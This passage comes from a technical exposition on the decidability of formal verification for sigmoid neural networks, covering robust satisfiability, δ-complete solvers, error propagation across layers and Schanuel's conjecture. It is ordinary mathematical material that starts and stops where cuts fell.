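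- If U and V are in the class, then U ∧ V and U ∨ V are too.

The condition on n and m requires at least as many equations as existential variables, or no equations. When there are more equations than variables, the formula can be true but never robustly true. For instance, two equations in one unknown define a curve in the plane, and a solution is a point where this curve passes through the origin, but a tiny shift can move the curve off the origin. In this case the procedure can answer only "false", so it can prove that a solution exists only when there are exactly as many equations as unknowns.

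Franek and colleagues designed the procedure to prove the theorem and do not claim that it is efficient. They provide a program, TopDeg, that computes the degree on boxes with few dimensions.

### Counting equations in a network

Written layer by layer, the violation query for the small network σ(x) + σ(1 − x) already contains equations. It asks for an x between 0 and 1 and hidden values h₁ and h₂ such that

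h₁ − σ(x) = 0, h₂ − σ(1 − x) = 0 and h₁ + h₂ − 5/4 ≥ 0.

This is two equations in three unknowns, so Theorem 1 does not apply. The same happens with every network, because each hidden unit adds one variable and one equation, while each input adds only a variable. A network with d inputs is therefore d equations short. There are two ways to fix this.

One is to replace h₁ with σ(x) and h₂ with σ(1 − x), which leaves σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − 5/4 ≥ 0. This has no equations, so Theorem 1 covers it with n = 0. The truth value stays the same because the input determines the value of each hidden variable. The new function is still interval-computable.

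Robustness is also preserved, which is less obvious because the layered formula allows a separate change in every equation. Let M again be the network's maximum and c the threshold.

- If M < c, the layered formula is false, and false formulas of this form are robustly false whatever the number of equations.
- If M > c, pick an input where the output exceeds c. Small changes to the equations shift the hidden values slightly, and the shifts carry through the layers to a small change in the output, which stays above c.
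- If M = c, lowering the left side of the final inequality makes the formula false.

Both encodings are therefore robust exactly when the margin is nonzero, but they tolerate different amounts of change. The substituted query with threshold 5/4 tolerates changes up to its margin of about 0.0051. In the layered version, changes of size ε in the two equations and the inequality can add up to 3ε, so it tolerates only about 0.0017. The tolerance can be even smaller in deeper networks, because later weights multiply the earlier changes.

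The other repair is to fix the input at a rational point. With x = 1/2 and the threshold lowered to 1.24, the small network leaves two equations in two unknowns, h₁ and h₂, which both range over [0, 1]. The solution is h₁ = h₂ ≈ 0.622. The degree is 1 and the inequality holds by about 0.005, so the procedure confirms the violation.

The degree test works for any sigmoid network whose hidden values range over [0, 1]. Each equation has the form hᵢ − σ(…) = 0, and its left side is negative when hᵢ = 0 and positive when hᵢ = 1. Continuously deforming every σ(…) to the constant 1/2 preserves these signs, so no zero reaches the boundary and the degree does not change. The deformed equations are hᵢ − 1/2 = 0, which have degree 1, so the original equations also have degree 1.

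A program can search for an input to fix by trying all rational inputs in turn. If M > c, this search succeeds because the output exceeds c on a whole neighbourhood, which contains a rational point. If M < c, no finite set of points proves it, so the program must also run the exclusion test of step 2 on the full layered formula. That test does not depend on the number of equations. Running both searches side by side settles every robust threshold query in its layered form, so Theorem 1's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

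Neither repair makes the degree test useful for threshold properties, because once the input is fixed, evaluating the network is simpler. The degree test is needed when an equation constrains the outputs.

### Exact outputs and equilibria

Suppose a network has d inputs and k outputs, and the query is whether it ever outputs exactly a given vector. Substitution gives k equations in d unknowns. Theorem 1 handles the network F above, where d = k = 2.

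The theorem always applies to equilibria, because N(x) = x has one equation for each component of the state. For example, a single unit that feeds its output back as its input has the equation x = tanh(x), with x between −1 and 1. The only solution is x = 0, where x − tanh(x) has zero slope, so a test that needs a nonzero slope fails. The degree test succeeds because x − tanh(x) changes sign, from about −0.238 at x = −1 to 0.238 at x = 1. Any unit whose response stays within 0.238 of tanh therefore has an equilibrium in the interval.

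With one output and several inputs, there are too few equations for Theorem 1, but the problem is still easy. If the output is above c at one point of the box and below c at another, it equals c somewhere on the line between them, and this remains true after a small change. If the output only touches c from one side, the query is a boundary case. So a program only needs to search for one value above c and one below, or prove that the output never equals c. Interval bounds are enough for both.

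### When rewriting a formula changes its robustness

Splitting an equation in two can turn a robust formula into a boundary case. So can writing the equation twice, as the first section showed with x − 1 = 0 on [0, 2]. This repetition can happen by accident when a formula describes a network, because the two copies of the equation can look different.

Consider a classifier with one input that outputs the probabilities of two classes, σ(x) and σ(−x). Does it ever output exactly (0.6, 0.4)? Written out, the query is

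∃x ∈ [−1, 1] : σ(x) − 0.6 = 0 ∧ σ(−x) − 0.4 = 0.

The query is true at x ≈ 0.405, but it cannot be robust because it has two equations in one unknown. The second equation repeats the first, since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). Without the second equation, the query is robust and the degree test decides it immediately.

The same applies to any network whose outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. Asking for an exact vector of k probabilities gives k equations, one of which is redundant. If the query includes all k, it is never robustly true, because a small change can make the required probabilities add up to something other than 1. If a solver runs forever on such a query, an engineer should check the encoding before concluding that the network is close to a boundary. Removing the redundant equation requires a proof that it is redundant, and bounds on the functions are not enough to prove this.

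### Fewer equations than unknowns

Most networks have more inputs than outputs, so a query about an exact output vector usually has fewer equations than unknowns. One can fix the surplus inputs at rational values and run the degree test on the rest. If the test finds a robust solution, the original query is robustly true. Franek and colleagues point out that the converse fails, because a system can have a robust solution that this method misses whichever variables one fixes.

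A classical example from topology, the Hopf map, has three equations in four unknowns:

x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ = 0, x₂x₃ − x₁x₄ = 0, x₁² + x₂² − x₃² − x₄² = 0.

The only solution is the origin, and the equations still have a solution after any sufficiently small continuous change. But fixing any one of the variables at a nonzero value leaves no solution, and fixing it at zero leaves three equations in three unknowns with degree 0.

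Franek and Krčál (2014), in *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations*, replace the degree with a test that also covers such cases. It determines whether every function within a distance α of f has a zero. The test uses the set of points where f has size at most α. If the values of f at the points where its size is exactly α can be extended to a continuous, nowhere-zero function on the whole set, then a change of at most α can remove the zeros of f. If no such extension exists, every function within α of f has a zero. The degree test is the special case in which the set is a ball and there are as many equations as unknowns.

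Whether an algorithm can carry out this test depends on the number of equations n and the dimension of the domain. Franek and Krčál work with piecewise linear functions on simplicial complexes, which are shapes glued together from segments, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. They prove that the problem is decidable in polynomial time for each fixed n if the dimension is at most 2n − 3 or n is at most 2. It is also decidable for every even n in any dimension, but no bound on the running time is known.

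For odd n of at least 3, the problem becomes undecidable at dimension 2n − 2. The theorem requires n to be odd, although the paper's abstract omits this condition. The robustness of a system is the largest α for which every function within α of it still has a zero. No algorithm can correctly report, for every such system, either that its robustness is greater than 0 or that it is less than 1, even though either answer is acceptable when both are true. The Hopf map, with n = 3 and dimension 4, has the smallest dimensions at which this happens.

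The positive results carry over to sigmoid networks by approximation. For any α and ε, an algorithm can replace the network with a close enough piecewise linear function and correctly report either that every function within α of the network has a zero or that some function within α + ε has none. The algorithm repeats this with smaller and smaller α and ε. If the query is robustly true, the second answer eventually becomes false, so the algorithm must give the first, which proves that a solution exists. If the query is false, interval bounds prove that it is false.

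The following table lists the cases for a network with d inputs from a box and k outputs, when the query specifies only an exact output vector.

| Outputs and inputs | Can an algorithm settle every robust query? |
|---|---|
| k = 1 | Yes, by finding outputs above and below the target |
| k > d | Yes, but only "no" answers can be robust |
| k = d | Yes, with the degree test |
| k even, or k < d ≤ 2k − 3 | Yes, with the filling test |
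| k odd and at least 3, d ≥ 2k − 2 | Franek and Krčál's theorems do not settle it |

In the last row, the undecidability proof uses domains with complicated holes, and a box has no holes. Franek and Krčál list deciding robustness on boxes as an open problem. If the query may also contain inequalities, the problem is undecidable on boxes too, because an inequality can restrict the box to a complicated shape. One such query is whether four class scores are ever exactly equal at an input where a fifth output is at least 1. This query has three equations and one inequality, usually with many more than four inputs.

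Franek and Krčál note that the undecidability also holds for systems of polynomials, so it does not come from the exponential function. Tarski's algorithm can decide whether such a system has a solution, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the solution would survive a small change. They extend the result to any class of functions that can approximate piecewise linear functions algorithmically. Sigmoid networks with rational weights form such a class, since a program can try one network after another until interval bounds show that one is close enough.

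Theorem 2 of Franek and colleagues turns this into a limit on quasi-decidability. It concerns queries of the form

∃x ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ : f₁(x) = 0 ∧ … ∧ fₙ(x) = 0 ∧ g(x) ≥ 0,

with d and n arbitrary, in a language that includes all piecewise linear functions with rational data. No quasi-decision procedure exists for this class if the procedure can learn about the functions only by requesting interval bounds on them, without reading their formulas.

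The proof supposes that such a procedure exists. The previous section's argument for boundary cases shows that a procedure that uses only bounds can be made to stop exactly on the robust queries, so it would recognise every robustly true query. A separate program can list piecewise linear functions near f and g, decide each of the resulting queries exactly, and stop when it finds a false one. Running the two in parallel would always produce one of the two answers that Franek and Krčál proved no algorithm can reliably give.

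The restriction to interval bounds is essential when all the functions are piecewise linear, as in ReLU networks, because an algorithm that reads their formulas can decide these queries exactly by linear programming, whether or not the queries are robust. For richer languages, Franek and colleagues leave open whether a procedure that reads the formulas could settle every robust query. Theorem 2 does not directly cover a language that contains only sigmoid networks, because these can approximate a piecewise linear function with corners but never equal it.

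## Solvers that answer up to a tolerance

The cell-splitting algorithm and the degree procedure never give a wrong answer, but they run forever on boundary cases. The solvers in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) always stop, but one of their two possible answers is weaker than the user would like.

Fast solvers for nonlinear problems use floating-point arithmetic, and rounding errors can lead them to wrong answers. Exact arithmetic or a separate check of every result would remove this risk, but both are hard to build and sacrifice much of the speed. So Gao and colleagues asked what a numerical method can correctly guarantee.

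### The weakened question

The user chooses a positive rational number δ. The δ-weakening of a formula replaces every equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ and every inequality f ≥ 0 with f ≥ −δ. A δ-complete solver always stops with one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that the δ-weakening has a solution.

Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so at least one answer is always correct. If only the weakened formula has a solution, both answers are correct and the solver may give either.

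For a violation query N(x) ≥ c, the weakening is N(x) ≥ c − δ. Take the earlier network N(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1), whose maximum M is about 0.462117, and let δ be 0.001.

| Threshold c | c − δ | Where the maximum lies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.469 | below both | "unsatisfiable" only |
| 0.4622 | 0.4612 | between them | either |
| 0.46 | 0.459 | above both | "δ-satisfiable" only |

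The overlap lets the solver stop. Comparing M with c may take unlimited precision, but the solver only has to compute M with an error below δ/2. It answers "unsatisfiable" if the result is below c − δ/2, and "δ-satisfiable" otherwise. If M equals c, it answers "δ-satisfiable" without relying on Schanuel's conjecture.

### The grid proof

The decidability proof first turns every inequality g ≥ 0 into an equation g − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number larger than the maximum of g. The result is a list of equations f₁ = 0, …, fₘ = 0 that must all hold at the same point of a box. The procedure then has four steps.

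1. Calculate an ε such that moving by less than ε changes each function by less than δ/4.
2. Lay a finite grid over the box so that every point is within ε of a grid point.
3. Compute each function at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. If all the computed values at some grid point are smaller than δ/2 in absolute value, answer "δ-satisfiable". If no grid point passes this test, answer "unsatisfiable".

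At a grid point that passes, the true values are less than δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 < δ, so the point solves the weakened formula.

If every grid point fails, then at each one some function has a true absolute value of at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8. Any other point x is within ε of a grid point, so the absolute value of that grid point's function is still larger than 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 at x. At every point, then, some function is nonzero, so the original formula has no solution.

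For example, suppose the query is whether N ever outputs exactly 0.463. It does not, because its maximum is about 0.0009 lower. The slope of N never exceeds 1/4, so ε can equal δ. With δ = 0.01, the grid has 401 points, and the one at x = 0 passes the test because this gap is less than 0.005. The answer is "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.001, the grid has 4,001 points and none of them passes, because the gap must be below 0.0005. The answer is "unsatisfiable", although "δ-satisfiable" would also have been correct.

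Unlike the cell-splitting algorithm, this procedure has a running time that the user can bound before starting, because the size of the grid depends only on δ, the box and the steepness of the functions. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables. In their companion paper on δ-decidability, Gao and colleagues show that the general problem becomes undecidable again if either the bounded box or the tolerance is removed.

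### Interval constraint propagation

A full grid is impractical, so the open-source solver dReal uses interval constraint propagation, which narrows the variables' ranges using each constraint before splitting any of them. Suppose x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y were above 2, then y² would be above 4, but x is at most 2. The solver can therefore narrow the range of y to [0, 2] in one step.

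Pruning alone can sometimes prove a threshold property. The first section's small network adds h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = σ(1 − x), and a violation requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.25. With x between 0 and 1, neither hidden value exceeds 0.731, so in a violation neither can be below 1.25 − 0.731 = 0.519. Inverting the sigmoid shows that h₁ ≥ 0.519 requires x ≥ 0.076 and h₂ ≥ 0.519 requires x ≤ 0.924. This narrower range for x lowers the upper limits on h₁ and h₂, and the steps repeat. After about fifteen rounds no value of x remains, which proves the property without any cuts. If the threshold is 1.24, violations exist, and pruning stalls with x between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

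The full algorithm keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the initial box.

1. If the list is empty, answer "unsatisfiable". Otherwise take a box from it.
2. Prune the box with each constraint in turn until nothing changes. If nothing is left of it, go back to step 1.
3. If some side of the box is at least ε long, cut the box in two, put both parts on the list and go back to step 1.
4. If every side is shorter than ε, answer "δ-satisfiable".

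The solver chooses ε so that every constraint function varies by less than δ across such a small box. For formulas that contain "or", a separate Boolean solver proposes which alternatives should hold, and the algorithm tests each proposal.

Gao and colleagues prove that this algorithm is δ-complete exactly when pruning meets three conditions:

- the pruned box lies inside the original box;
- if the pruned box is not empty, the interval bounds on the function over it include zero;
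- pruning never removes a solution.

They show by example what goes wrong without each condition. Without the first, pruning could keep returning large boxes, and the algorithm would never stop. Without the second, pruning could shrink [−1, 1] to the single point 1 for the equation x² + 1 = 0, and the solver would report a near-solution where the function equals 2. Without the third, pruning could delete every box, and the solver would always return "unsatisfiable".

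The second condition is too weak. The proof assumes that f is close to zero on a small box whenever the bounds on f include zero. This is true only if the bounds tighten as boxes shrink. An implementation could bound x² + 1 by −1,000 and 1,000 on every box and never prune anything. It would meet all three conditions and still answer "δ-satisfiable" for every δ.

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) gives a stronger version that closes this gap. It requires every point in a nonempty pruned box narrower than ε to satisfy the constraint weakened by a fixed multiple of ε. Interval arithmetic on a sigmoid network can meet this requirement because the computed range is never wider than a fixed multiple of the cell's width.

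### What a "δ-satisfiable" answer proves

A "δ-satisfiable" answer does not show that a violation exists. With the threshold 0.4622 and δ = 0.001, a solver may return x = 0 as a candidate even though the network never reaches the threshold. Evaluating the network precisely at x = 0 can show that this candidate is not a violation, but it cannot rule out violations at other inputs.

Asking the solver about a slightly higher threshold ensures that any violation it reports is real. Kong and colleagues needed genuine counterexamples for formulas that mix "there exists" and "for all", because their solver could not use false ones for pruning. They strengthened the counterexample condition by some ε and solved it with a tolerance δ′ smaller than ε. For a threshold property, the solver is asked whether some input x has N(x) ≥ c + ε. A "δ′-satisfiable" answer guarantees an input with N(x) ≥ c + ε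 − δ′, which is above c. An "unsatisfiable" answer guarantees that N stays below c + ε.

Repeating both queries with ever smaller tolerances settles every threshold property whose margin is not zero. If M is below c, the solver eventually answers "unsatisfiable" to the original query. If M is above c, it eventually finds a real violation using the strengthened query. Franek and colleagues note more generally that a δ-complete algorithm gives a quasi-decision procedure for any class of formulas that also contains their negations, because one can run it on a formula and its negation in parallel. For threshold properties, the two approaches can therefore settle the same cases.

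This equivalence does not hold for equations. The equation x = 0 has a solution in [−10, 10], but a δ-complete solver can only answer "δ-satisfiable", however small δ is. That answer does not prove that a solution exists, because when δ is at least 10⁻²⁰, the solver may also give it for x² + 10⁻²⁰ = 0, which has no solution.

Running the solver on the negation does not help. The negation is that every x in the interval satisfies x > 0 or x < 0. This condition fails only at x = 0, and its weakening, x > −δ or x < δ, holds everywhere, so the solver never has to reject the negation. The degree test, by contrast, uses the signs at −10 and 10 to prove that a solution exists.

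The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Gao and colleagues wrote that an early version of the quasi-decidability theorem "in essence agrees" with their own result for existential formulas, despite different definitions. Franek and colleagues object that δ-decidability does not imply quasi-decidability in general, since it gives a definite answer for only one of the two truth values. They add that all these approaches can depend on how one models a perturbation. The example x = 0 supports this point, because relaxing an equation to a pair of inequalities discards the sign change that makes its solution robust.

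The main defence of the weaker answer, from Gao and colleagues, is that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". In *Descriptive Control Theory*, Gao (2014) goes further and claims that the relaxed formula is the one that matters, because reasoning about continuous systems involves numerical errors anyway.

This argument is persuasive for a limit on a physical quantity. If a controller may command at most 0.4622 and the most it ever commands is 0.4621, no engineer should rely on the difference. The argument does not apply in mathematics, where a statement is either true or false. For mathematical problems, Gao and colleagues recommend trying a smaller δ after each "δ-satisfiable" answer. The argument also assumes that δ describes a disturbance that could really happen, which is doubtful when the solver relaxes equations inside the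 network.

### Tolerance at each neuron grows on the way to the output

A formula that describes a network layer by layer has an equation for each hidden unit, and the δ-weakening relaxes all of them. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 0:

h₁ = σ(x), h₂ = σ(40h₁ − 20), y = 10h₂.

The output is largest at x = 0, where both hidden values are 1/2 and y = 5. The property y < 5.05 therefore holds with a margin of 0.05. Let δ be 0.01.

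If the hidden units are substituted away so that the formula contains only the input, the weakened query is whether y can reach 5.04. It cannot, so a δ-complete solver must return "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

In the layered formula, h₁ may be as large as 0.51. Then 40h₁ − 20 is 0.4 instead of 0, and h₂ may be as large as σ(0.4) + 0.01, or about 0.609. The output can reach about 6.09, so a tolerance of 0.01 at each neuron becomes a tolerance of more than 1 at the output. Because 6.09 is far above the threshold, the solver may answer "δ-satisfiable", and it could do so even if the threshold were 6.

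The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which limits how much errors can grow from layer to layer. Let w be the largest sum of absolute weights going into any unit of a layer. If the previous layer's values are off by at most e, this layer's values are off by at most (w/4)·e + δ. In the example, w/4 = 10, so h₂ is off by at most 11δ and the output by at most 110δ. Relaxing the final inequality adds another δ. To be sure of a proof, the user needs 111δ < 0.05, so δ must be below about 0.00045.

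With five hidden layers that each multiply errors by 10, the last hidden values could be off by 11,111δ. If each layer multiplies errors by a factor r below 1, the total error never exceeds δ/(1 − r), however deep the network is. For tanh, whose slope can reach 1, the factor is w instead of the sigmoid's w/4.

The error that a tolerance δ allows also depends on how the equation for a single unit is written. The equations h = σ(z) and h·(1 + e^z) = e^z define the same value of h, but at z = 5, relaxing the first by δ allows an error of δ in h, while relaxing the second by δ allows an error of only about δ/149.

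Isac and colleagues put the tolerance only on the output, so the query y ≥ 0 becomes y ≥ −ε. They consider a tolerance at every neuron more intuitive and leave the relationship between the two definitions for future work. The bound above gives part of that relationship. Any input that satisfies the output version also satisfies the layered version with the same tolerance, but an input that satisfies the layered version is guaranteed to satisfy the output version only with a tolerance that may be many times larger.

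### How hard the relaxed problem is

For formulas with addition, multiplication, the exponential function and sine, Gao and colleagues prove that the bounded δ-problem is NP-complete. The exact problem is undecidable once sine is allowed. The bounded δ-problem is in NP because a candidate solution is a grid point, which has a reasonably short description and takes polynomial time to check. It is NP-hard because real variables can encode Boolean ones, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a tolerance below 1/2 keeps the two values distinct.

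The theorem requires all variables to range over one fixed bounded interval and every function in the formula to come from a fixed finite list. The second condition prevents unlimited nesting, since evaluating nested functions can take time exponential in the number of levels. It therefore excludes networks of arbitrary depth when each is written as a single function. Introducing a new variable for each intermediate result avoids the nesting, but then the tolerance applies at every neuron.

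In a separate result, the tolerance is on the output. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, study how to compute the smallest and largest values that a function of a network's outputs takes over a set of inputs. They assume that the network and the function are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their steepness has a fixed limit.

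Isac and colleagues rely on this work for the result that computing a network's maximum to within ε is NP-complete in the size of the network and ε. Their reduction to a single output extends the result to a relaxed version of any combination of linear conditions. Allowing a tolerance therefore makes the sigmoid problem decidable, but in the worst case the problem is about as hard as exact verification of ReLU networks, which is also NP-complete.

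### Verisig's differential equations

Ivanov and colleagues obtain δ-decidability by instead turning a sigmoid network into a hybrid system, which combines differential equations with sudden switches between modes. Their method uses the fact that the sigmoid σ has slope σ(1 − σ).

For a unit with weighted sum z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then g starts at 1/2 when t = 0, equals σ(z) when t = 1, and satisfies

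g′(t) = z · g(t) · (1 − g(t)).

The hybrid system has one mode for each layer. It starts every unit at 1/2 and follows this equation until t = 1. Then it switches modes, computes the next layer's weighted sums from the final values, and resets the units to 1/2 and the clock to 0. Its final output is exactly the network's output. Reachability over bounded ranges was already known to be δ-decidable for hybrid systems with computable dynamics, so the result applies to the network.

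For a network alone, the detour is unnecessary because the sigmoid is computable and the grid proof applies directly. The detour helps when the network controls a vehicle, because the vehicle's motion also follows differential equations, so one tool can analyse both. However, relaxing every constraint of the hybrid system also relaxes the switches between layers, so errors can grow as in the example above. In a control loop they can grow further, because each output affects the next input.

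Ivanov and colleagues produced Verisig's results with Flow* after finding that dReach, which offers the δ-guarantee, scaled poorly. Flow* handled a few hundred neurons per layer. It computes a region that contains every reachable state. If that region avoids all unsafe states, the system is safe without any tolerance. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

One of their tests was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. They proved that the car earns a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof failed between −0.60 and −0.59. They then found a real counterexample at −0.60, where the car earned only 88.

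### Four meanings of "complete"

A complete verifier, in the usual sense, stops on every query. No known verifier for sigmoid networks does this while always giving exact and correct answers, but some descriptions of branch-and-bound tools still use the word "complete".

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a version of its algorithm as complete. That version bisects the input box, computes interval bounds and processes the cells in the order it creates them. This is essentially the cell-splitting algorithm, so on a sigmoid network it is guaranteed to stop only when the margin is nonzero.

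Even then, the order in which cells are processed matters. Suppose the threshold for N is 0.4. The output equals 0.4 near x = −0.862, so the bounds on any cell containing that point are always inconclusive. A search that always finishes the leftmost cell first would keep splitting cells around this point forever and never reach x = 0, where the violation is obvious. Processing the oldest cell first avoids this problem.

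Tools for ReLU networks can do better by splitting on the hidden units. Each unit has two linear cases, so after finitely many splits only linear problems remain, and exact arithmetic can solve those even when the margin is zero. This does not work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Splitting a sigmoid's input range tightens the linear bounds, but no piece of the curve is exactly linear, so no finite number of splits leaves only linear problems. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends this kind of splitting, called branch-and-bound, from sigmoid and tanh to a general class of activation functions.

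| Kind of tool | When it stops | Result if the maximum equals c |
|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting of ReLU units | Always | Finds that N reaches c |
| Input splitting for smooth activations | When the margin is not zero | Runs forever |
| δ-complete solver | Always | "δ-satisfiable" |

Researchers in constraint solving use "complete" in yet another sense, for pruning that never discards a solution. This is the third condition on the list for interval constraint propagation. In verification, the property is part of soundness, because it guarantees that an "unsatisfiable" answer is correct. A solver can have this property whether or not it always stops.

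## The exact touching case and Schanuel's conjecture

When a network's maximum M equals its threshold c, the cell-splitting algorithm runs forever, and a δ-complete solver returns "δ-satisfiable", which leaves open whether the network reaches c. Settling this case exactly requires proving the equation N(x*) − c = 0, where x* is an input at which the network N reaches its maximum.

This is hard for two reasons. First, in a network with several hidden layers, the formula for N has exponentials inside exponentials. Second, unless x* is a corner of the box, we usually know it only through equations, such as the condition that the slope of N is zero at x*.

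### Touching cases that algebra settles

The simplest touching case is σ(x) on the interval [−1, 0] with threshold 1/2. Since σ is increasing, its maximum is σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The output is therefore always at most 1/2 but not always below 1/2, although interval bounds alone would never prove either fact.

The network σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) from the earlier sections has maximum (e − 1)/(e + 1), which is transcendental because e is. The network therefore cannot touch any algebraic threshold, whether rational or irrational like √2/3.

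A network can also touch its threshold in the middle of the box, at an irrational input. Take

K(x) = 25σ(2x) − 36σ(x) + 5, for x between 0 and 2.

Numerically, K rises from −0.5 at x = 0 to about 1 near x = 0.693 and then falls to about −2.16. Writing y for e^x turns the distance to the threshold 1 into a fraction of polynomials:

1 − K(x) = (y − 2)²(7y − 1) / ((1 + y)(1 + y²)).

On this interval y is at least 1, so the right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only at y = 2. The maximum is therefore exactly 1, at x = ln 2. The touch comes from the squared factor (y − 2)², which a computer can find by factorising the polynomial.

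### One hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues also use the substitution y = e^x in their proof for networks with one hidden layer. They first rescale the inputs so that all the weights become integers. Each hidden unit then has the form 1/(1 + e^(−b)·P), where b is its bias and P is a product of integer powers of the new variables. If the numbers e^(−b) and the ends of the new variables' ranges are rational, the question can be stated using only addition, multiplication and order, so Tarski's algorithm decides it.

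These assumptions exclude all nonzero rational biases and endpoints. They allow K on the interval from 0 to ln 8, but not on the interval from 0 to 2. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption on the parameters mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can satisfy it. This doesn't help here, because in a touching case such a change can reverse the answer, and in every other case cell-splitting already works.

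For rational parameters, though, the assumptions are unnecessary because Hermite's theorem shows that e is transcendental. We can choose a whole number k so that every constant in the rewritten question is a whole-number power of t = e^(1/k). Tarski's method then eliminates the variables and leaves a finite list of conditions such as p(t) = 0 or p(t) > 0, where each p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. Since t is also transcendental, p(t) is zero only if every coefficient of p is zero. Otherwise, a close enough approximation of t gives the sign of p(t). Every threshold property of a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network with rational weights, biases and box is therefore decidable without any conjecture, even in the touching case.

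In the worked network, for instance, the question whether M ≥ c reduces to

(1 − c)·e − (1 + c) ≥ 0.

The coefficients 1 − c and 1 + c cannot both be zero, so the left side is never zero for rational c.

The argument fails if the query uses an input both on its own and inside a sigmoid, as the equilibrium condition N(x) = x does. Replacing e^x with y then leaves x in the formula, and x equals ln y. With a single variable, we can still use Lindemann's theorem that e^x is transcendental if x is algebraic and nonzero. This is the one-variable case of Schanuel's conjecture. From it, Servi (2006), in *On the First Order Theory of Real Exponentiation*, concludes that there is an algorithm that takes a polynomial p with integer coefficients and stops exactly when p(x, e^x) = 0 has a solution.

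Lindemann's theorem implies that p(x, e^x) can touch zero only at x = 0 or where a factor of p repeats, as in K. Suppose p does not factorise and p(x, e^x) touches zero at some x other than 0. Its slope, which is also a polynomial in x and e^x, is zero there too. By Lindemann's theorem, x and e^x are not both algebraic, so the two polynomials can both be zero there only if they share a factor. A short calculation shows that they do not. The equation x = tanh(x) from the section on the degree test illustrates the exception at x = 0, where its solution has zero slope.

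### Exponentials inside exponentials

With a second hidden layer, even a maximum at a corner can be out of reach of the proved theorems. The network σ(σ(x)) on [0, 1] is largest at x = 1, where it equals about 0.675038. Could this number be rational? If it equalled a rational c, then

e/(1 + e) = ln(c/(1 − c)).

Hermite's and Lindemann's theorems show that both sides are transcendental, which does not rule out that they are equal.

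Schanuel's conjecture does rule it out. The numbers 1 and e/(1 + e) are linearly independent over the rationals because e is irrational. According to the conjecture, at least two of the four numbers

1, e/(1 + e), e, e^(e/(1 + e))

are then algebraically independent. The number 1 is rational and e/(1 + e) is a fraction built from e, so the independent pair can only come from e and the last number. The last number is therefore not rational, and neither is σ(σ(1)).

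In practice, a computer can compare σ(σ(1)) with any particular threshold by calculating digits. For c = 0.675, five digits are enough. The conjecture implies that this comparison finishes for every rational c.

Some exact equalities do hold between nested exponentials, and an algorithm has to recognise them. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel’s Conjecture*, describe a test for whether an expression built from rational numbers by arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms is zero. It runs two searches in parallel:

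- One search calculates more and more digits and stops if they show that the value is not zero.
- The other search looks for whole-number relations between the exponents that ordinary algebra can prove, and uses each relation to remove an exponential.

In σ(s) + σ(−s) − 1 with s = σ(1), the exponents s and −s add up to zero, so the algorithm replaces e^(−s) by 1/e^s. The expression becomes a fraction in e^s that simplifies to zero whatever the value of e^s, which proves that the expression equals zero.

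There are finitely many exponentials, so the algorithm can remove them only finitely often. Once no relation is left, Schanuel's conjecture implies that the remaining exponentials are algebraically independent. The expression is then zero only if it cancels identically, which the algorithm can check. If the conjecture is false, the value might be zero without an algebraic proof that it is. Both searches would then run forever, but neither would give a wrong answer.

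### The gap bound

Another way to prove an equality is to know how small a nonzero difference between its two sides could be. For example, if the difference is either zero or larger than 1/1,000 in absolute value, a calculation that places it within 1/1,000 of zero proves that it is zero.

The network K shows how this works. Its touching point solves the equation e^x − 2 = 0. Let

g = 7y³ − 29y² + 32y − 4, with y = e^x,

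which is the numerator of 1 − K multiplied out. At the solution y is 2, so g is an integer, and a nonzero integer has absolute value at least 1. It is enough to show numerically that g is smaller than that.

First, a test based on Newton's method shows that the equation has a solution near 0.693. In the one-variable version of Servi's test, one needs numbers a₀, a₁ and a₂, all at least 1, such that near the starting point

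1/|f′| < a₀, |f′| < a₁ and |f″| < a₂.

If these bounds hold within 1/(2a₀²a₁a₂) of the starting point and |f| at the starting point is below 1/(4a₀³a₁a₂), then f has a zero within that distance, and the slope of f at that zero is not zero. For e^x − 2, the values a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 3 work. The distance is then 1/18, and |f(0.693)| is about 0.0003, which is below the limit of 1/36. Within 1/18 of 0.693, |g| stays below 0.2. Since g is an integer at the solution, it must be zero there.

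Macintyre and Wilkie's weak form of Schanuel's conjecture generalises this. Let f₁, …, fₙ and g be polynomials with integer coefficients in x₁, …, xₙ and e^x₁, …, e^xₙ. A solution of f₁ = … = fₙ = 0 is nonsingular if the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives is not zero there. With one variable, this just means that the slope is not zero. The weak conjecture is that an algorithm can compute, from these polynomials, a positive whole number η such that at every nonsingular solution

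g = 0 or |g| > 1/η.

Such an η always exists. By a theorem of Askold Khovanskii, the system has only finitely many nonsingular solutions, so g takes only finitely many values at them, and the nonzero values are bounded away from zero. Nobody has proved that a program can find η.

With a program for η, one can settle every threshold property, including the touching cases:

1. Give each unit's weighted sum its own variable, so that no exponential contains another. Turn the inequalities into equations by adding squares, for example N − c = w², and combine all the equations into one equation g = 0 by adding up their squares.
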